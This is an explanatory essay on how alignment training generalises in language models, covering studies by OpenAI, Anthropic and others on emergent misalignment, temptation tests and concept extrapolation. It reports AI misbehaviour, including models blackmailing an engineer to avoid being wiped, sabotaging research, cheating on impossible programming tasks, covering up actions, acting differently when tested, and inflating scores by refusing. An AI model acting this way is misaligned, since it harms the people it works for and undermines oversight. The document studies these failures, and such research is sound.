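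A model can also look better behaved by refusing to answer. The model trained on all the subjects refused 23.9% of the questions in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the model with standard training, and its refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when the researchers considered only the questions that both models answered, the model trained on all the subjects still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so the additional refusals explain at most part of its improvement.

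The beneficial training also made good behaviour harder to override. Jagadeesh and colleagues told the models to play a medical adviser who gives misleading and overconfident answers. On five tests about health and mental health, the average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144 for the model with standard training, and from 0.455 to about 0.336 for the model with beneficial training. Telling the models to be a careful adviser helped both about equally, so the beneficial training hadn't simply made the model ignore its instructions.

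### Bad behaviour in one subject

Researchers first found this kind of spread in bad behaviour. As Jagadeesh and colleagues recount, Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on a narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, can begin to misbehave in unrelated ways. This is called emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since seen models trained on narrow misbehaviour give harmful advice, deceive people and try to sabotage safety research.

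The OpenAI researchers produced it themselves by training two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. One had not yet been through any of the reinforcement learning, and the other had already had the beneficial training. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Model with beneficial training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
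| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's published rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The model from before reinforcement learning lost as much on the general tests as on the medical ones, although it had been trained to give bad advice only about medicine. Scores on the medical tests started lower, so they had less room to fall. The other model also learned to give bad medical advice, but much less of the damage carried over to the general tests. It had also had far more reinforcement learning of every kind, and Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that any long course of reinforcement learning might protect a model in this way, whether or not it rewards good behaviour.

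One explanation for emergent misalignment is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and that later training selects one of them. A model trained to give dangerous medical advice may come to imitate a malicious or careless character, who would also lie and cheat elsewhere. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite two findings that fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues found patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to toxic characters, and strengthening them made the model misbehave on many tasks. Dupré la Tour found that training on bad advice suppresses features connected with being a helpful assistant, and that switching them back on restores good behaviour.

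The explanation also suggests that giving the model another reason for its bad behaviour could stop the spread. Wichers and colleagues told models to misbehave during training, and these models were then less likely to misbehave when nobody told them to. Similarly, a diner who hears that the cook ruined the risotto because a customer had asked for it that way has no reason to expect bad gnocchi.

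### Examples of good behaviour, and reasons for it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, found that good behaviour sometimes hardly carries over from training, even to very similar cases. It used tests that tempt a model to do something unethical. In one, the model is working through a company's emails when it learns that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Others give it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically 22% of the time on average.

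The researchers first generated thousands of similar situations and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI didn't give in. The table compares this approach with their other attempts. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
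| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last row, the user faces the temptation and the AI only gives advice. Yet training on this data worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests.

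Training on situations like the tests improved the model's scores on the tests but not on a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas the model trained on advice did better on both. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like situations, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have this training.

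Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than showing examples of it. Their experiments support this, but none varied only the reasons given for good behaviour. To get the AI to explain itself, they told it to oppose deception, respect rules and leave final decisions to humans, and then removed this instruction from the transcripts. The new transcripts may therefore differ from the old ones in what the AI values as well as in how much it explains. The benefit of training on advice about dilemmas also depended heavily on the quality of the advice. As a last step, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

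In the same study, a reward model seems to have carried its judgements over badly. When the researchers chose training transcripts by their reward model's scores, the results were even worse than when a language model picked transcripts in which the AI resisted. They think the reward model was bad at recognising good behaviour in these situations. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness training used ordinary conversations in which the AI had no tools. That had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but it was no longer enough once they could act by themselves.

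The researchers helped close this gap with a small change to the conversations. They added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions, and left the user's request as it was. The model's behaviour on the temptation tests then improved faster, even though the tools were no use for the request. Perhaps a model that has only declined harmful requests in plain conversations treats the absence of tools as part of the situation, much as the CoinRun agent treated the wall.

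Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved noticeably worse in one of these tests when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, even though the situation was otherwise identical. Some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have been specific to the character "Claude". To change the model's predictions about how AIs in general behave, they trained it on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

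### Which rules affect each other

Training a model to follow one rule might also make it follow some other rules more closely, without affecting the rest. Andy Liu measured this in *may research note* (2026) for nine rules from documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote to govern their models. Three concerned honesty, such as not telling white lies, three concerned discrimination, and three concerned the model's effect on its users, such as not exploiting their psychological weaknesses.

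For each rule, Liu generated requests that set it against another value, such as the user's autonomy, and used direct preference optimisation to train a separate copy of a small model to put the rule first. Liu then tested every copy on all nine rules. If the original model follows rule j at a rate of b, and the copy trained on rule i follows it at a rate of a, the spread from i to j is

(a − b) / (1 − b)

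Suppose the original model avoids white lies in 60% of the test cases, and training it not to use stereotypes raises this to 70%. The spread is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so the training removed a quarter of the white lies. With nine rules, there are 9 × 8 = 72 such figures.

The pattern of which rules affect each other was fairly stable. When Liu repeated the training with different splits of the data into training and test cases, the 72 figures correlated at about 0.8. When another model was trained on the same rules, its figures correlated with the first model's at about 0.63. The pattern is therefore not just specific to one model, though both models had similar training.

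The pattern is harder to predict in advance. Liu recorded a model's internal activity when it followed a value and when it went against that value, and took the average difference as the value's direction inside the model. Two values count as similar if their directions are close. This similarity had a correlation of 0.32 with the measured spread, about half the correlation achieved by training a second model. Similarity between written descriptions of the values predicted the spread significantly less well.

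This fits the formula for neural networks, in which spread depends on shared weights. It also partly answers Goodman's question about which respects matter when we call two things similar, because designers can look for the similarities the model uses. But a correlation of 0.32 leaves most of the pattern unexplained, and nine rules are too few to show whether the method would work for a whole constitution.

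### Why transfer can be broad and still disappointing

Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) is much gloomier than one might expect after these experiments. Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't supposed to take.

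This is a general assessment rather than a single experiment, so it can't be compared number for number with the OpenAI study, but the two conflict less than they seem to. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that training on health improved behaviour on most other tests, which doesn't mean the behaviour became good. The score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks was 0.400, nearly three times the score without the training, but the model still cheated a great deal. That result would impress someone asking whether anything spreads from health to programming, but not someone who has to release the model.

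Good behaviour also doesn't seem to be a single trait. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared a range of OpenAI's models on many alignment tests and found an average correlation of only 0.107 between two tests. This is higher than chance would produce, and they take it as a sign that the tests share some underlying tendencies, but it is low enough that a model's score on one test is usually a poor guide to its score on another.

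Gains seem to shrink with distance from the training, though this depends on how we measure distance. The beneficial training raised scores by 20 points on new conversations of the same kind, by 9.1 on average across the 53 independent tests, and by 3.6 across the 16 of those tests that used data from real users. This looks like a generalisation gradient, but the figures may not be comparable because the tests differ in difficulty and room for improvement.

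Similarity in subject matter is a poor guide to whether training will carry over. Training on health conversations carried over to programming, and training on advice to users about dilemmas carried over to the model's own decision about whether to blackmail Kyle. The transcripts of AIs resisting temptation were very close to Anthropic's tests but did little good without reasons. A model could learn from them to behave well whenever it recognises one kind of set-up, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical shortcut. The health conversations and the advice about dilemmas both called for judgement in many different situations, so a trick for one kind of set-up would have helped less.

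If that is right, varied situations may matter more than explicit reasons. The OpenAI researchers got broad transfer by rewarding answers that met criteria, and they didn't set out to teach the reasons behind those criteria, so reasons can't always be necessary. Reasons may still help a great deal when the training cases are all alike, because the model can learn from an explanation which feature matters. For example, an AI that refuses to sabotage a rival by falsifying records might be honest, obedient or just uninterested. If it says that falsifying records would be deceptive, there is less doubt that it is meant to value honesty.

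Some of the disagreement may also come from the tests. A model may behave differently when it realises it is being tested than when it thinks it is dealing with a real user. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a recent study in which models prone to reasoning about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Tests like these are therefore more reliable for comparing two models, as Jagadeesh and colleagues did, than for estimating how often either will misbehave.

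Models can also generalise differently from the same cases because of what they learned beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave, after their initial training on text but before any training on examples of good behaviour. The examples were compatible with more than one value, and the documents affected which one a model carried to new cases, so two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values. A set of health conversations that improves one model's behaviour everywhere might therefore do much less for a model with a different history. Jagadeesh and colleagues say their method still needs testing on more kinds of model.

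## Proposals for extending an agent's values to unfamiliar situations

Designers can't train an AI system on every situation it will meet, and the cases they do train it on usually fit more than one set of values. One response is to build a system that can work out how its values apply to a new case. Another is to have the system keep several interpretations of its values and ask a person when they conflict.

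Stuart Armstrong (2026) defends the first response in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*. The post is part of a series in which he calls this ability value generalisation and argues that nobody can align AI with human values without it.

### Huskies and plucked chickens

Suppose a program learns to tell wolves from huskies, but only the wolves in its training photographs are standing on snow. It may learn to detect snow instead of wolves. Armstrong distinguishes three ways in which such a program could handle a photograph of a husky on snow:

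- In naive generalisation, the program applies what it has learned without any change and calls the husky a wolf.
- In guided generalisation, people notice the mistake and correct it, for instance by adding photographs of huskies on snow.
- In explicit generalisation, the program itself recognises that the labels might refer to either the animal or the background, and works out which was meant.

Armstrong wants to build systems capable of the explicit kind, and divides the task into three stages. First, because almost every situation is new in some way, the system has to notice when one is new in a way that matters to its values. If a robot that has only looked after adults enters a house with unfamiliar wallpaper and a baby, only the baby should make it pause. Next, the system has to pick out the concepts relevant to the decision, such as how fragile babies are. Finally, it has to weigh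 those concepts, reach a verdict and revise it in response to criticism.

Armstrong thinks that language models are already good at the last stage, because they can compare what different moral views imply about a case, but that they need someone to describe the case in the right terms. Plato supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken in response. Armstrong gave the language model Claude Fable 5 a disguised version of this story. In it, a scientist defines humans by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing, and a listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck, arguing that it is too small, pale and stupid to be human. Claude answered that the fellow was human. It mentioned Diogenes and recommended using a plucked bird, but didn't consider that the fellow might be one.

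This is weak evidence, since most people would probably also take a "fellow" to be a person. Armstrong admits that the wording was misleading, but says that AI systems will have to cope with misleading descriptions. A commenter objected that the people in the story can see the chicken, while the model gets only a few words. Armstrong agreed that a language model combined with a good scene-describing system could solve this case, but he expects the combination to fail in other cases. He cites self-driving cars, which he says still need human oversight because they can't handle novel situations consistently.

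### Why observation may not be enough

According to Armstrong, a system can test its beliefs against the world, but it has nothing comparable to test its values against. Scientists refined the concept of heat and abandoned the idea of a vital force because of what they observed. A system whose goal is to prevent human suffering can't abandon the concept of suffering just because a new model of the world predicts events better. It has to find whatever in the new model best corresponds to suffering.

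Exploration can also reveal a conflict without resolving it. In one of his examples, a program playing a boat-racing game finds that it can score the most points by going round in circles. Further play will confirm that this works, but won't show that the designers wanted it to race.

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example about death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. A police AI with that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. The definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always occurred together, until medicine made it possible to stop a heart without the other two. We can observe that a transplant patient wakes up, but we also have to decide that this matters more than whether the heart stopped.

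The argument seems too strong as a general claim, because designers can leave some of people's judgements out of the training data and check whether the system predicts them. This test doesn't help much when people haven't made up their minds, as with imperfect digital copies of human minds, or when the system can influence what people say. And as Armstrong points out, a system that can predict what people would consider best won't necessarily do it.

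### What concept extrapolation has achieved

Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to a new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. The programme grew out of Armstrong's earlier work on "model splintering", in which features that used to occur together no longer do. *concept extrapolation key posts* collects his posts on the subject.

Armstrong and colleagues tested a method called ACE in *CoinRun*, using the game in which agents learned to run to the end of a level instead of getting the coin. The method works as follows:

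1. The agent trains on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end.
2. It explores 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward, and saves images from the first 50 steps of each.
3. ACE compares these images with the training data and produces two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end.
4. A person looks at an image that scores highly on each candidate and chooses the one that shows the right goal.
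5. The agent practises for 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

The researchers then tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, using the average of both candidates without asking | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.70% |

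The standard agent had no practice in the new levels, so practice could explain some of the gain. But it had already trained for 200 million steps, and another 100,000 would probably have made little difference on their own. The ACE agent also turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping at the end wall.

*Goal Misgeneralization* showed that varying the coin's position during training also works, but ACE needed only unrewarded exploration and one answer. However, the algorithm is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it finds the two candidates. CoinRun also has only two obvious candidates.

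Aligned AI, the company behind ACE, had already tried the idea on images. In Leask, Armstrong and Gorman's *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, a classifier was trained on photographs of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. It separated the training images perfectly but failed on new ones because it relied on brightness. The company's algorithm used unlabelled photographs to find a second rule that also fit the labels and identified the tanks correctly. A person could choose between the two rules by looking at the two images on which their results differed most.

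*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* turned this into a public test. In the labelled images, every smiling face has "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The program also gets unlabelled images, and in some of these the face and the word conflict. It has to learn one classifier for faces and another for words. A program that used the word for both would classify every word and half of the faces correctly, an average of 75%. Aligned AI's method scored 92.5% when only 10% of the unlabelled images contained a conflict.

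One commenter replied that the test was really about sorting unlabelled images into four groups, and that a system prepared for every possible split would need more than two classifiers. The company answered that it intended the test as a simplified model of monitoring a system in use, where features that engineers expected to stay together might separate.

### Does the programme have a method?

When a reader of the 2026 series asked for concrete examples of the research, Armstrong declined to give all the details, but said the plan was not to train models on transcripts of people reasoning about new moral problems. He said such transcripts could help models reach verdicts, but people don't use explicit verbal reasoning to notice that a situation is unfamiliar. His answer suggests that he thinks current training doesn't teach models to notice unfamiliar situations, but he didn't explain how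 he would teach this.

An older objection is that success with image classifiers may not tell us much about powerful AI. In Nate Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Rob Bensinger compares the two problems to building a safe bridge and a safe elevator. Soares thinks it is worthwhile for AI to ask about ambiguous data, but he doesn't think this shows how to make a highly capable system pursue the concept people choose, especially if its abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training.

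Armstrong replied that the aim is for a system's reward function to change whenever its model of the world does, so that its values keep up with its new abilities. His colleague Rebecca Gorman added that researchers have to scale the problem down to something they can study now, and said that the idea that some of the methods might carry over was "a hopeful statement". The CoinRun result came a year later and partly answers Soares, because the ACE agent pursued the goal the person chose. But its designers could train it directly on a separate reward function, and it is less clear how to do the same with a language model whose values are spread across the weights it uses for everything else.

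### Might better models learn this anyway?

Armstrong believes that people have a general ability to handle new situations, and that language models lack this ability and probably won't develop it. One commenter on the series argued that language models learn human values from human writing, so their values should extend about as far as ours do unless later training spoils them.

Recent results give this argument some support. OpenAI's training on health conversations improved behaviour in unrelated subjects without any explicit mechanism for value generalisation. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI systems had devised methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of alignment failure. The best methods also worked on a test the systems hadn't used during development, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to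 eight hours.

But these ten failures were already well understood. Armstrong's first stage is about noticing a problem that nobody has described, which is harder to test. OpenAI's model also cheated on many impossible programming tasks even after its health training. Ordinary training therefore seems to provide part of the ability, and perhaps a growing part, but it hasn't yet made models reliable.

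Armstrong concedes that a well-trained image model could probably pass the husky and tank tests because it has seen enough photographs. He says this wouldn't count as generalising to new cases, because the extra data would have made the cases familiar. That is reasonable, but it makes his claim about language models hard to refute, since he could attribute any success to the training data. It would help if he specified in advance a test that a larger model trained in the usual way should fail. He does plan to set benchmarks for each stage, and says his programme doesn't depend on the claim. He thinks the work becomes more urgent if models are about to acquire the ability to generalise anyway, because they might learn to extend their knowledge before anyone has taught them to extend their values.

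### Making AI more capable

Armstrong accepts that his research would make AI more capable. To extend "smiling" to "true happiness", for example, a system has to learn a lot about how smiles, hormones and reported feelings are related, and it could use the same skill for any other goal. One commenter doubted that the work would add much capability. Armstrong disagreed, though he hopes to find a version that adds little.

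Armstrong wants to do the research early, while models are weaker and easier to control. He also favours a company over an academic group, because a company can keep dangerous results secret. An independent ethics board would own the intellectual property and could block its use. If the board thought the main research too dangerous, it could tell the company to make money from safer ideas it had set aside. Armstrong admits that the board would have little power if the staff could leave and continue the work elsewhere.

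Secrecy also makes it harder to answer the objection that he has no method. Outsiders would have to trust the company's own tests, even though the programme is supposed to produce AI that people have good reason to trust.

### Keeping several rewards and asking

The CoinRun agent that asked for help used a simple form of the second approach. It kept two reward functions that fitted its training and asked a person to choose between them. A robot carrying coffee across a desk could do the same with two candidates, one that rewards only speed and another that also subtracts 8 points for passing close to a laptop.

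| Route | Speed only | Speed and laptop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, close to the laptop | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Long, well clear of it | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If there is no laptop on the desk, the short route scores higher under both candidates, so the robot can take it without asking. If there is a laptop, the candidates rank the routes differently. A robot that considers them equally likely and doesn't ask should take the long route, which is worth 7. If it asks first, it can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5, so it should ask if the interruption subtracts less than 1.5 points. If it is already 90% sure that only speed matters, the short route is worth 9.2 without asking and the expected value after asking is 9.7, so asking adds only 0.5.

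Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study how a robot can find out what to ask about. Their robot learns from demonstrations, and they assume that a person is more likely to demonstrate a route the higher it scores on

β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + … + βₙθₙφₙ

Here φₖ is how much of feature k the route has, θₖ is how much the person cares about it, and βₖ is how consistently she attends to it while demonstrating. For the laptop, θ is zero if she doesn't care about it, and β is close to zero if she cares but is too busy keeping the cup upright. The product is close to zero in both cases, so we can't tell from the demonstrations which is true.

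The robot therefore checks how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If the cup is always upright but its distance to the laptop varies widely, she probably wasn't attending to the laptop. The researchers use simulations to work out how much variation to expect when someone does or doesn't attend to a feature. The robot then tells her it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. In simulations and in a study with a real robot arm, these targeted questions recovered people's preferences significantly better than random questions or simply collecting more demonstrations.

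*GIFT* (2026) tries to use less guidance by basing a robot's reward on the person's broader intention instead of on coincidental correlations in training. The reward is meant to adapt to new objects without retraining.

### What asking costs

Each question takes up a person's time, but one answer can settle many cases. When a person says whether an unsmiling face marked "HAPPY" is happy, the program learns which classifier to use for every other image too. However, the computation can grow quickly with the number of features. With 10 features that a demonstrator may have neglected, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of neglected features, and with 20 there are more than a million. Merker and colleagues therefore use a language model to concentrate on the features a person is likely to care about. They also assume that the robot starts with a list of relevant features, whereas Armstrong's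 second stage is about finding them.

If every candidate omits an important feature, the robot gets no signal that it should ask. Suppose the person in the coffee example also wants the robot to keep away from a sleeping cat. If there is no laptop on the desk, the short route past the cat still scores best under both candidates, so the robot takes it without asking. Agreement between candidates is reassuring only if at least one of them is close to what the person wants.

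A mentor may also be expensive or unavailable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent can earn high rewards by asking a mentor, even when some mistakes are permanent and the mentor isn't perfect. But its bound on how much the agent loses while learning grows exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) instead studies an agent that has no mentor but can choose not to act. The agent judges how risky a situation is by its distance from familiar cases. It gets nothing done when it abstains, and it needs a suitable measure of distance, because moving a coin a short way can matter much more than changing all the wallpaper.

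People can also give wrong answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that even if every training label is correct, an agent might learn to predict either the correct label or the label a person would give. Asking a person more questions won't distinguish these goals as long as she answers correctly, and if she makes a mistake, her answer favours the goal of predicting the label a person would give.

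Armstrong raises a related problem about how an AI system should describe a situation to the person it asks. It has to leave out most of the details, and what it leaves out can change the answer. A system asking about a plan for a farm, for example, has to decide whether to mention insect suffering. To decide well, it already needs some idea of what the person would care about in a situation she hasn't considered.
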